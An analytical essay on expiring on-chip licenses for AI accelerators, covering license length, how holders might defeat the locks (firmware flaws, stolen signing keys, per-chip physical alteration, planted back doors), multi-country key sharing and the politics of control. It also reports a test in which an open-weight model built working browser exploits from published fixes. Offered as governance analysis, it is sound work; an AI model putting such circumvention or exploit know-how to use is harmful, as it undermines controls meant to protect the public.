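Epoch AI calculates that a training run longer than about nine months is a poor investment, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. A six-month license therefore covers around two-thirds of the longest run a developer would sensibly plan. A holder might also be partway through a run when renewals stop, and one that was five months into a six-month run would need only 30 more days to finish.

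However, the final run uses only part of the computing needed to build a new model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments. A holder who still had to develop their methods would need considerably more computing than the table shows, though copying published methods would reduce the extra amount.

### How long a license should last

A 30-day license lets an honest holder keep running through an outage of up to 30 days, but it gives a holder who breaks the rules just as long, because the chip can't detect whether the holder lost its connection or refused to connect. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right length as an open question. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests days, while Foster uses six months as an example.

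Renewing early somewhat improves the tradeoff between tolerating outages and limiting misuse. If a hospital renews a seven-day license only when it runs out, a storm on the sixth day leaves it with one day to restore its connection. If it renews every day, it always has at least six. A rule-breaker who chooses when to disconnect will wait for a renewal and get seven days under either schedule. However, if the issuer cuts a holder off without warning, the holder can keep running for an average of 6.5 days under daily renewal, compared with 3.5 under weekly renewal.

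Daily renewal suits security blocks with a capped allowance that each license refills. It doesn't suit chips with 100 fuses, because burning one a day would use them up in a little over three months. It also doesn't suit an isolated site where somebody has to carry the files in and out. Holders in either situation will want longer licenses, which will let their chips run longer offline.

The issuer can also set the length according to the size of the fleet. If it wants to keep a disconnected holder below a certain amount of work, the longest license it can grant is:

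license length = permitted work ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

With the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> as the limit and 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, the results are very uneven.

| Chips | Longest license |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days |
| 700,000 | 10 hours |

A hospital or university could go most of a year between renewals, which greatly eases the trade-off for the holders least able to cope with an outage. The largest data centers can afford backup connections and staff to maintain them, but a 10-hour license would be difficult even for them, because a half-day fault at the issuer would stop the whole site. An issuer might reasonably accept a higher limit for these sites, and so a greater loss if one ever broke away.

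Basing license length on fleet size also gives a holder a reason to look small. A hundred shell companies with 1,000 chips each would all qualify for 290-day licenses. Together they would have 100,000 chips and enough running time for 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the intended limit. The chips wouldn't have to be in one building, since O'Gara and colleagues report strong interest among developers in training across several sites. To prevent this, the issuer needs to know who really owns the chips, which investigators struggle to find out in smuggling cases.

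An issuer could also base the length of a license on how much it trusts the holder. Foster would worry less about Google in the United States than about a company setting up in Malaysia, so an issuer could give Google a six-month license and the other company a one-week license. But an issuer can't recall a license from a chip that has gone offline. If a government seizes Google's data center the day after a renewal and keeps the chips offline, it can run them for the rest of the six months. The issuer therefore has to consider both the applicant and anyone else who might take control of the chips before the license expires.

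## Removing the lock from chips already in hand

When the last license expires, the chips stop computing, but the holder still has them. The holder can hire engineers, buy laboratory instruments and try to remove the lock for as long as the money lasts. If they succeed, the limits on offline running time no longer apply.

How quickly the holder can get the chips working again depends mainly on whether the work has to be repeated on each one. A flaw in the chips' shared firmware may take years to find, but using it on one more chip might take minutes. Physically altering a chip takes nearly as much labor and equipment for the ten-thousandth chip as for the hundredth.

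Large training runs need thousands of chips, so having to remove the lock from each chip separately is a real obstacle. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that stealing a powerful model may require compromising only one chip, while breaking rules on developing models requires compromising a large number. Petrie therefore prioritizes stopping cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips.

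### One flaw for every chip

Once the holder's engineers have learned to exploit a bug in the firmware that checks licenses, they could automate the exploit and unlock all the chips in a data center within days.

If a holder is still renewing licenses, the manufacturer can fix the flaw in a new release and the issuer can refuse to license any chip without it. CNAS proposes a security module on each chip that would force users to update. But a disconnected holder has no reason to install a fix that restores the lock, and the chip receives no signal that one exists, so the flaw stays usable for as long as the chips work.

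The holder may not even need a flaw in the version its chips were running when it disconnected. Rollback protection doesn't block newer releases, so if the manufacturer publishes a flawed one a year later, the holder could get a copy from another customer and install it. Suppose the manufacturer publishes 12 releases, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake that defeats the license check:

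chance of at least one usable flaw = 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 46%

The 5% figure is invented, but the risk grows with every release. A disconnected holder can pick the worst of the twelve versions instead of moving on from each bad one as an honest holder does.

A stolen signing key would have the same effect without any flaw. With the manufacturer's firmware key, a holder could sign firmware that has no licensing rule, and the chips would start it as if it were genuine. Petrie adds that an employee of the manufacturer could do the same damage by inserting a back door or signing a modified version. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists key revocation among its features, so the company could presumably retire a stolen key, but the chips would have to receive that instruction, and a disconnected holder can keep it from them. (Theft of the issuer's key would let a holder write its own licenses,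 which is a question of how the issuer protects its keys.)

Security blocks don't depend on replaceable firmware, so a bad firmware release can't unlock them. But this also means the manufacturer can't repair a mistake in the circuit, which would remain in every chip already sold, including those of honest holders.

### Altering chips one at a time

If the holder finds no shared flaw, it has to interfere with the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say the pace depends on how often an alteration succeeds, how much suitable equipment the holder can get, and how much time and money each alteration takes, but they don't estimate any of these. Ansari judges that editing or probing thousands of chips individually is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors", but doesn't give a calculation.

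Some technical trends make the lock easier to remove, and others make it harder. O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and ion-beam instruments are getting cheaper, and that chipmakers' methods for diagnosing faulty chips also help attackers. But chips are getting harder to work on, with smaller features beneath more layers of metal. Attackers will be able to use the instruments of the next several years on a chip sold today, while the design of its lock will stay the same.

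Some evidence suggests that people will do laborious work on AI hardware in bulk. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports that, in November 2023, assembly lines were reconfiguring consumer graphics cards for AI data centers. Rearranging the parts of a graphics card is far easier than altering circuits inside a chip, so the example is mostly relevant to locks in a separate component. Petrie and Aarne think an attacker could detach a lock added to a finished product more easily than one built into the main chip. A partial defense is to pair the components so that each checks the others' identity and won't work in a new combination.

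A stronger defense is an enclosure that destroys the chip's secrets, or the chip itself, when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on the market with the highest US government rating for this kind of protection, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although someone broke an older IBM model. But those devices are security processors, and an enclosure for an AI chip would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat without giving an attacker a way in. It would also have to avoid false alarms, since even a low rate would interrupt work in a cluster of thousands of chips.

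Self-destruction protects a large fleet less well than a single device. If the holder has 10,000 chips and ruins 500 while learning how to open the enclosures, it has lost 5% of the fleet. It must still open each remaining enclosure without triggering self-destruction, which slows the work. The enclosure doesn't protect against a firmware flaw, which the holder can exploit without opening anything.

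The unlocked chips also have to keep running. Petrie and Aarne quote figures showing that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day. If an alteration lasted only until the next restart, the holder would need to automate it or have technicians repeatedly redo chips they had already unlocked.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A computer network's defender has to stop every attack, because a single success is enough for the attacker. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that thousands of security blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to defeat one after another. The attacker must defeat every block according to the paper's introduction, but only a majority according to its description of the design.

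The argument is strongest when each block needs its own physical alteration and the alterations fail independently. The share of chips that survive the process is then:

yield = (chance that one alteration succeeds)<sup>number of alterations</sup>

Take a chip with 10,000 blocks whose attacker has to defeat about half.

| Chance that one alteration succeeds | Chips that survive 5,000 alterations |
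|---|---|
| 99% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 61% |
| 99.999% | 95% |

Even an engineer who makes only one mistake in a thousand edits would ruin almost every chip. The security transistors sit right next to the circuits they control, which is meant to make mistakes more likely. The design also relies on the chip's features being too small for most common editing instruments to resolve.

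Labor is the other obstacle. If each alteration took one minute, which is probably very optimistic, one machine would need about three and a half days per chip, and 100 machines would need most of a year to process 10,000 chips. If each alteration took an hour, the same machines would need 57 years. So Ansari's judgment looks right for a chip with thousands of independent blocks, unless somebody finds a way to make alterations both very fast and extremely reliable. That judgment is less certain for the firmware design, where an attacker may have only a few places to alter.

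The calculation doesn't apply to a mistake that all the blocks share. If the manufacturer copies one circuit 10,000 times, every copy has the same logic errors, and a method that defeats one block probably defeats them all, however many there are. To address this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes mixing several block designs with different layouts and different cryptography. Suppose a chip has four designs with 2,500 blocks each, and each design has an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that all four are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If only one is sound, the attacker still has to alter 2,500 blocks by hand.

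Real designs won't be fully independent, because the same engineers may write all four and repeat a misunderstanding. The designs also share a chip, so an attacker who upset many blocks at once with electrical interference would avoid most of the labor. To counter this, the paper suggests that the blocks make their critical checks at random times and that detectors reset the allowance when they sense interference. Ansari's doubt about the 40,000-transistor limit matters here because these detectors are among the defenses that need the extra space.

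Another possible gap is a path through the chip that no block controls. If a programmer could do useful calculations using only that path, the holder wouldn't need to disable any of the 10,000 blocks. As with a firmware flaw, the same program would then work on every chip of that design. The paper's remedy is to audit the layout to make sure that several blocks gate every path. This is demanding on a chip with 80 billion transistors, but the manufacturer can do it before production, and an attacker would then have to find a path the auditors missed.

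### A secret project and a hostile state

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so a laboratory that unlocked a few dozen wouldn't defeat its purpose. The main opponent it considers is a well-funded group outside government, such as a clandestine $1 billion project with hardware experts. It also considers a more ambitious case, in which a state has the chips and attacks them openly, perhaps with secret knowledge of cryptography and a role in making the chips.

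The paper claims "strong resistance to sophisticated circumvention attempts" but doesn't give a separate verdict for each opponent. Its countermeasures seem more convincing against the secret project. A budget of $1 billion spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 per chip, well above the price of an H100, so money alone wouldn't rule out physical work. The project would have more trouble finding enough specialists and machines unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne expect a company cheating a domestic regulator to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might become a whistleblower, though Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens. A state working in secret might use hundreds of people.

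Ansari argues that, for companies and non-state groups, the lock only has to make circumvention cost more than compliance. That comparison applies to a cloud company, which can comply. A smuggler with 2,400 diverted chips can't get licenses by complying, so they would compare the cost of unlocking the chips with the cost of getting computing power elsewhere, such as from older chips that never had a lock. If those older chips are plentiful, a moderately strong lock may make the locked chips not worth stealing.

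A state that has openly broken an agreement can search for flaws without hiding. Petrie and Aarne imagine it assigning thousands of technical experts to the task, then applying any flaw they find to its entire fleet. Making 5,000 delicate alterations to each chip would still be expensive, but that many experts are much more likely to find a mistake that makes the alterations unnecessary. The many-blocks design therefore protects best against chip-by-chip alteration, which a capable state would try to avoid.

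A state may also have planted a back door years earlier, during design, packaging or manufacture, so that it appears in a whole production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. Under a treaty, the countries that the locks restrict might insist on helping to design them, and Petrie and Aarne warn that this would give those countries a chance to introduce subtle flaws.

Random inspection can catch some of this. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one in a thousand finished devices, with detailed imaging of at least some of them. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. For 10,000 altered devices, it would be over 99.99%. But inspectors would still have to recognize the alteration, and the complexity that helps protect security circuits from attackers also makes back doors hard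 to find. If the back door is part of the approved design, a chip containing it looks the same as all the others.

Two rival blocs might each supply a security processor, with the device shutting down if the two processors disagree. Neither bloc could then unlock the chips with its own back door. Aarne and Petrie say raising the cost of security from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost wouldn't necessarily rule out the design. It still wouldn't stop a state with an advanced chip factory from making chips without a lock.

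### How fast the chips come back

Once the holder has a working method, the number of chips it has recovered is:

chips recovered = chips treated per day × days × yield

The next table shows two cases for 10,000 chips. The rates are illustrative because nobody has published real ones. In the slow case, technicians at 20 workbenches alter chips by hand, spending two days on each, and half the chips survive. In the fast case, the holder has found a firmware flaw and only needs to load software. The table assumes that each chip starts work as soon as it is unlocked and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second.

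| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips treated per day | 10 | 2,000 |
| Yield | 50% | 99% |
| Working chips after 5 days | 25 | 9,900 |
| Working chips after 180 days | 900 | 9,900 |
| All chips treated after | 1,000 days | 5 days |
| Time to 10<sup>25</sup> operations (EU threshold) | 340 days | 32 days |
| Time to GPT-4's training compute | 493 days | 64 days |

Without a lock, 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in 29 days, so the lock delays the holder by three days in the fast case and about ten months in the slow case.

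In the slow case, the delay depends heavily on how much the holder spends. Doubling the number of workbenches shortens the time to the EU threshold from 340 days to 240. With 1,000 workbenches, the holder would treat 500 chips a day, finish all of them in 20 days and reach the threshold in 68. Per-chip work therefore guarantees a long delay only if equipment or skilled people are too scarce for the holder to expand that far. A rich state might well manage that expansion for a lock with a few weak points, but if the lock has thousands of independent blocks, even two days per chip is an optimistic assumption about how fast the holder could work.

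Neither case includes the time it takes to find the method. A fast attack that takes three years to discover unlocks no chips during those years, while a technician with a known physical method could start on the first day. The issuer can't count on a long search, though, because a holder that expects to lose its licenses can study a few chips while the rest run normally, then disconnect when the method is ready.

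O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the short working life of AI chips limits the damage from a successful attack, because manufacturers fix known flaws in the next generation and attackers have to start again. Using many different chip designs also limits the damage, since one flaw then affects only part of the world's supply. Both protect the wider system, but neither helps relock the 10,000 chips in the disconnected holder's building, which may all be the same model.

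### How long earlier locks held

Companies have put locks on mass-market hardware before, and hobbyists, pirates and cryptocurrency miners have tried to remove them. These are the approximate times until each lock's first major public defeat.

| Lock | Introduced | Held for |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining | February 2021 | About 3 weeks on the first card; about 14 months until full removal across the range |
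| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | About 13 months |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Nearly 4 years |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | More than 10 years |

The three-week figure comes from Nvidia itself mistakenly releasing a test version of its driver without the limit. This is a small example of how one official release can undo a lock on every device that accepts it.

There are good reasons to expect a serious lock on AI chips to outlast most of the locks in the table, which lasted anywhere from weeks to a decade. An expired license doesn't have to detect a particular kind of work, as the mining limit did. A hobbyist may be happy to open one console and alter it by hand, but someone training a large model would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips. Commercial customers have also rarely paid for strong protection. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a defense of the protected environments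 built into processors, attributes much of their history of failures to this lack of demand. It gives the example of Intel's SGX, which once had a defense against replayed memory contents but lost it because it slowed the processor.

But Nvidia would design an AI lock under similar commercial pressure. Aarne and Petrie note that chip companies rush out new products to stay ahead of competitors, and that buyers are poorly equipped to judge a chip's security. They expect a patient, open process with expert review to produce considerably safer designs. If the lock is developed like any other feature of next year's GPU, it will probably hold up about as well as earlier commercial locks did.

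The record may also overstate how secure these locks are. None of them had to withstand a government that had seized thousands of devices and assigned a large staff to opening them. Microsoft let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the rest of the system. Many console owners also keep installing updates because they want to play online, which lets the manufacturer repair flaws after the first break. The table counts only public defeats. Hobbyists usually announce their success, but a state that had learned to unlock AI chips would have good reason to keep the method secret until it needed the chips.

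## Who issues the renewals, and what happens if the issuer fails or is captured

The chip accepts any license signed with the issuer's private key, so how well it restrains a particular holder depends on who controls that key. A holder who controls it can sign its own licenses and doesn't need to bypass the chip's license check.

Most technical proposals leave it to others to decide who issues renewals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible issuers, but treats the choice as outside its scope. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips get periodic authorization from the "compute provider", which could be a private company. Petrie argued in 2024 against letting chipmakers decide who gets a license, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. Chipmakers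 could still deliver licenses that a regulator had signed.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the guarantee processor and would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set its rules. If only the owner can change the rules, the lock is a voluntary commitment that the owner can withdraw.

### One issuer, three holders

Suppose the US government is the only issuer. A foreign buyer, such as a data center company in Malaysia, can't sign its own licenses or vote in American elections, so the lock constrains it as much as the hardware allows. The buyer could also lose its renewals in a trade dispute, even if it had followed every rule.

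An American developer can't sign licenses either, but it can sue the issuer and lobby Congress. The government already has other ways to control a company on its territory, such as fines and search warrants, so the license mainly adds a fixed date by which the developer has to ask permission. That is useful if the developer is stalling, but much less so if it has enough influence to ensure the issuer never refuses. A refusal could idle billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the issuer would be under heavy pressure to sign.

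If the government that issues the licenses also runs the training project, it can sign its own licenses, so the lock constrains everyone except that government. If the United States had promised other countries to limit its training runs, the locks on its own chips would not assure them that it was keeping the promise. It could also stop its rivals' chips while keeping its own running.

Foster says the rest of the free world won't accept President Trump deciding alone who may run GPUs. He also says that scientists he knows who have worked in Europe and Asia mistrust Washington more than he would ever have believed.

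### Any four of six

Foster's remedy is to give six countries a key each and let any four of them issue a license. In general, if there are *n* keys and a license needs *k* of them:

countries needed to block a renewal = n − k + 1

With six keys and four required signatures, any three countries can block a renewal. A member that wants to renew its own chips has to persuade three others to sign. Foster would choose the members from the six or eight countries that control essential steps in making AI chips, and he mentions the Netherlands, France, Germany, South Korea and Japan.

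One way to split a key uses a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and four points determine a cubic curve. The secret key is the height at which a cubic crosses the vertical axis, and each country gets a different point on the curve. Any four countries can reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Three countries can draw a cubic through their points for every possible key, so even together they learn nothing about it. (Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.)

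The complete key exists briefly on whichever computer reassembles it, and anyone who copied it there could then sign licenses without the other countries. Cryptographic methods can avoid this by computing a signature from the separate pieces without assembling the key. Alternatively, each country can sign with its own key and the chip can count the valid signatures. Petrie suggested a similar scheme in which a fraction of approved regulators, such as two-thirds, sign each license. Each security block would then have to store six public keys and check four signatures, which would make it larger.

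*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which the chips for a large training run start only after every party approves the run, so each party has a veto.

The number of signatures also determines which accidents are most likely. Suppose each of six keys has an independent 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of destruction.

| Signatures needed | Countries needed to block | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
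|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 26% | Practically none |
| 3 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.009% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 1 | Practically none | 26% |

The 5% is invented, and real keys might not fail independently. If all six countries bought the same model of signing device, one flaw in it could expose every key. But in general, each extra signature required makes theft harder and makes it easier for refusals or accidents to stop the chips.

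Sharing the license keys doesn't restrain the United States if it can bypass them. In Petrie's firmware design, the US government could order Nvidia to sign firmware containing a different public key, and then license its own chips without asking anyone. The six countries would therefore have to share control of firmware signing too. Security blocks avoid this problem because nobody can replace the public key in their circuits. The government could still order new chips without the blocks, but it would need a chip factory to cooperate.

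### Refusing by doing nothing

A shutdown command requires somebody to decide, send an order and get it obeyed. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes a July 2026 US proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. This could work well against an American company that fears the fines, but a foreign holder could ignore the order.

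Petrie describes regulators revoking the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses", although this takes effect only when the existing licenses run out.

Requiring signatures to renew a license, rather than to shut the chips down, changes the result when governments disagree. Suppose six countries split three to three over a holder. If a shutdown order needs four signatures, the chips keep running, but if a renewal needs four, they stop. When all six countries vote, an even split is the only case in which the two rules give different results. The results differ more often when some countries don't vote. If three signing offices are closed because of a strike or a change of government, nobody can renew a license, even if no country objects to the holder. Parts of the US government shut down similarly when Congress fails to pass a budget.

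A country can also block renewals quietly by blaming a technical fault. Because each license names a chip or answers a particular chip's nonces, three countries could single out one company. They could also refuse every renewal until the others made an unrelated concession, such as one on trade. Petrie presents a general delay as a benefit, since regulators could slow the supply of licenses to everyone after discovering very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system, but the chips have no way to detect why the signatures haven't arrived.

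### Stolen keys

A holder with enough stolen keys could sign unlimited licenses, and the issuer might not find out. The best clue might be a data center that has stopped applying for renewals but still draws a lot of electricity.

Security blocks need so many signatures that computers have to do the signing, so locking the keys in a vault isn't practical. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends *hardware security modules*, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. An intruder might not be able to copy the key out of such a module, but could still use the module to sign licenses until someone noticed the break-in.

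The paper also proposes different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, stealing one batch's keys would free 50,000 chips, or 5%. The issuer could spread each customer's chips across the batches, so that a holder with 50,000 chips would gain control of only about 2,500. But six countries would then have 120 keys to guard, and if each country kept all 20 of its keys in one building, thieves would need no more break-ins than before.

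Security blocks can't accept a new public key, so after a theft the affected chips stay outside the issuer's control permanently. In the firmware design, an update could replace the key, but the thief wouldn't install it.

### Destroyed keys

If nobody could sign licenses, every chip would stop working when its licenses ran out. Chips with the public key built in would never work again. A hostile state with its own unlocked chips might target the keys in a war, and under Foster's rule it would need to destroy only three countries' keys.

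*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups of a country's key in several places. Suppose each storage site has a 2% chance of a successful burglary and a 2% chance of destruction. Keeping copies at three sites reduces the chance of losing the key from 2% to 0.0008%, but raises the chance that thieves get a copy from 2% to nearly 6%. Encrypting the copies makes them less useful to thieves, but the country then also has to protect and back up the password.

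Foster wants the system to survive the loss of a whole government, and gives the example of Taiwan's, which might not exist after a military attack. If Taiwan's key disappeared, the other five countries could still issue renewals, but any two of them could now block one. After a second loss, all four remaining countries would have to agree. An invader that captured Taiwan's key intact would have one of the four signatures it needed.

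As long as at least four members remain, they can divide the same key again among a new group of six. But the old pieces would still work with one another, so the members would have to trust each other to destroy them.

The firmware design makes recovery simpler, because Nvidia could get the chips working again by signing firmware that contains a new public key. But the same power would let Washington bypass the other countries, and the six can't easily remove it without also losing this way to recover.

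### Emergency licenses

A courier can deliver licenses during an ordinary outage, but a war could cut a data center off from most of the signing countries for months. One answer is an emergency license that needs fewer signatures.

If any two countries can sign an emergency license that lasts three days, they can sign a new one every three days and run any chip indefinitely. This would largely defeat the purpose of requiring four signatures.

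To prevent this, the chip would have to limit how many emergency licenses it accepts, for example to ten in its lifetime. The firmware design could count them by burning fuses, if the chip has spare ones. The main security block design has no permanent memory, so a holder could reset the count by switching the power off and on. Those blocks would also need antifuses to keep the count.

An issuer could instead leave a sealed 30-day reserve of licenses at each site, but that would let every holder, including a rule-breaker, run offline for 30 days longer.

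### Pressure on the signers

Six keys offer less protection if one government can influence several of the signers. Japan, South Korea and Germany all depend on the United States for part of their defense. If all three signed at its request, the United States would have the four signatures it needed to license its own projects and would in practice be the only issuer.

A country outside the group, such as China, could stop American chips without obtaining any keys if it persuaded or frightened three members into withholding their signatures. This is probably easier than getting four members to sign an improper license, because a member can withhold its signature without doing anything visible.

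Criminals or spies might also threaten or bribe the officials who operate the keys. A country can divide its own key among five officials and require three of them to sign, so that controlling one is not enough to produce a signature. This works better for occasional decisions than for billions of automatic signatures, and it means more people have to be reachable in an emergency.

### Beijing's questions and Nvidia's answer

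On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspicion of a hidden off-switch in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, the regulator cited US lawmakers' call for tracking features and unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator demanded explanations and supporting evidence under Chinese laws on data security and personal information.

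After China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, the company denied that anyone could control its chips remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then wrote a company post opposing kill switches, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing was urging local companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

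CSIS treats the H20 episode as an early example of the backlash that embedded controls can provoke. It draws a comparison with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet partly because they worried about US control through its software. Beijing also wants to promote its own chipmakers and might have discouraged H20 purchases anyway, so the episode is weaker evidence than it looks. But if an unproven suspicion can worry buyers, a real lock with an American issuer would probably worry them more.

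### Is an expiring license a kill switch?

Nvidia calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure, and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. With an expiring license, a chip stops when its license runs out unless the issuer renews it. A hacker who steals the issuer's keys can renew licenses to let chips run, but can't use those keys to order somebody else's chip to stop.

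The hacker could still stop chips by destroying the keys, blocking renewals or exploiting a flaw in the lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* states that its blocks must not let an attacker disable legitimate chips, steal data or alter calculations. Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure is therefore sound if there is one issuer with one key. Sharing the keys answers part of the objection, but it lets three governments block renewals for everyone.

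Nvidia also lists many products that contain its GPUs, including MRI machines and air-traffic radar. A rule limited to AI chips for data centers would not cover most of these, but a hospital that rents data center GPUs would still depend on the issuer.

The post's comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair. Both schemes rely on a central set of keys that many people would have to trust and that others would want to steal, but a license key doesn't reveal what a chip is computing.

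The most basic disagreement is about who should be in control. Nvidia accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as a phone's remote wipe. An expiring license can't meet that condition, because it wouldn't restrain a holder who could switch it off.

### What supporters say

In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that critics have confused location checks with kill switches. Software that answers a ping can't slow a chip down or turn it off, and a smuggled chip would keep working in its new location. The group adds that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

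The first point is correct. The second goes further than the text the group quotes, under which nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." That text doesn't ban such mechanisms, although the original draft did rule out disabling chips without due process.

Neither point is a defense of expiring licenses, which do turn chips off. Foster, who cosponsored the Act, openly wants mandatory licenses later, so opponents can reasonably see location checks as a first step toward them. He defends licenses by arguing that they would force governments to discuss who should have this power. He expects AI safety conferences to "start having" real consequences once countries have to agree on the conditions for a license.

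Nvidia has softened its position on tracking since 2025 and will require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Letting a government decide whether chips run would be a much larger concession than accepting its help in finding them.

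### Power over other people's chips

O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving regulators too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them would create new risks. A government with the only license key could shut down a company for political reasons by refusing to renew its licenses, or merely threaten to. That threat becomes more powerful as AI becomes more important to the economy and the military.

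*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions approval by several parties as a way to reduce the dangers of on-chip enforcement. Foster's arrangement would be an improvement for a buyer in Malaysia, because the United States couldn't cut the buyer off unless two other countries agreed. It would offer much less to China, which Foster wants to keep from getting the chips. Four friendly governments could also license their own projects and refuse everyone else.

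A treaty between rivals would need a different rule, such as requiring both an American and a Chinese signature on every license, so that neither country could secretly exempt its own locked chips. But each could then stop the other's chips by refusing to sign, and both governments would probably want to keep some unlocked chips in reserve for a war. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose global regime draws on nuclear agreements, acknowledge that the political will for such a system may not exist.

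The issuers could limit their discretion by publishing conditions and automatically renewing licenses for any holder who meets them, unless four countries object. Three countries could then no longer stop a company by doing nothing. However, this rule would run on the issuers' computers, and the chips would still stop without signatures, so the countries would have to trust one another to keep those computers signing. Anyone who broke into the computers could also approve licenses.

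## What the delay is worth

Even if the governments that sign licenses agree with one another and the locks work as designed, a holder who breaks with those governments still has the chips and may eventually unlock them. An obvious objection is therefore that the scheme only delays a determined holder.

That objection treats two different periods as one. The *window* is the time after renewals end when the chips still work offline. The *outage* starts when the last license expires and lasts until the holder gets the chips working again. Only the outage delays the holder, because every chip runs at full speed during the window. A holder who knows the chips will soon stop will probably use the window for the most important work.

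A long window also shortens the outage, because the holder can study the lock on a few spare chips while the rest keep running. If that work starts on the day the holder disconnects:

outage = time needed to remove the lock − window

Suppose removing the lock takes 200 days and, for simplicity, the whole fleet comes back at once.

| License | Window | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 199 days |
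| 30 days | 30 days | 170 days |
| 180 days | 180 days | 20 days |

Each extra day on the license gives the holder another day of full use and shortens the outage by a day. If the holder needed only 100 days to remove the lock, a six-month license would cause no outage.

### Time to respond

An outage gives investigators time to trace the chips and the people who moved them, and gives governments time to put pressure on the country where the chips ended up. If the first sign of trouble was a missed location check, investigators may need several weeks just to work out who has the chips.

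Defenders can also use the time to fix weaknesses they already know about. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches all their users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model that anyone can download and run, used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It did this without human help, for about $1,000 each, but didn't manage the same with Chrome.

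If a holder had attacks like these ready when its chips stopped, a month's outage would give many users time to install the fixes. But new fixes reveal new weaknesses, so the holder could start again once the chips were working again. The delay is worth most when defenders have a specific task to finish in that time, and it is worth much less if nobody uses it.

### How fast idle chips lose ground

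While a holder's chips sit idle, everyone else keeps buying new ones. The holder's share of the world's computing power falls by this rule:

share left = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)<sup>years idle</sup>

Petrie's ten-month doubling time comes from an older Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, a holder whose chips were idle for 20 months would keep a quarter of its former share.

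Recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and expects similar growth in 2026. An Epoch AI estimate from January 2026, covering all the major chip designers, gives 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report a lower figure, 2.5-fold, for the computing power sold each quarter rather than the whole stock. The stock would settle at 2.5-fold growth only if sales kept growing that fast for several years.

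| What grew | Growth per year | Share left after 6 months idle | Share left after 20 months idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stock since 2019 | 2.3× | 66% | 25% |
| Quarterly sales since 2024 | 2.5× | 63% | 22% |
| World stock in 2025 | 3× | 58% | 16% |
| World stock since 2022 | 3.3× | 55% | 14% |

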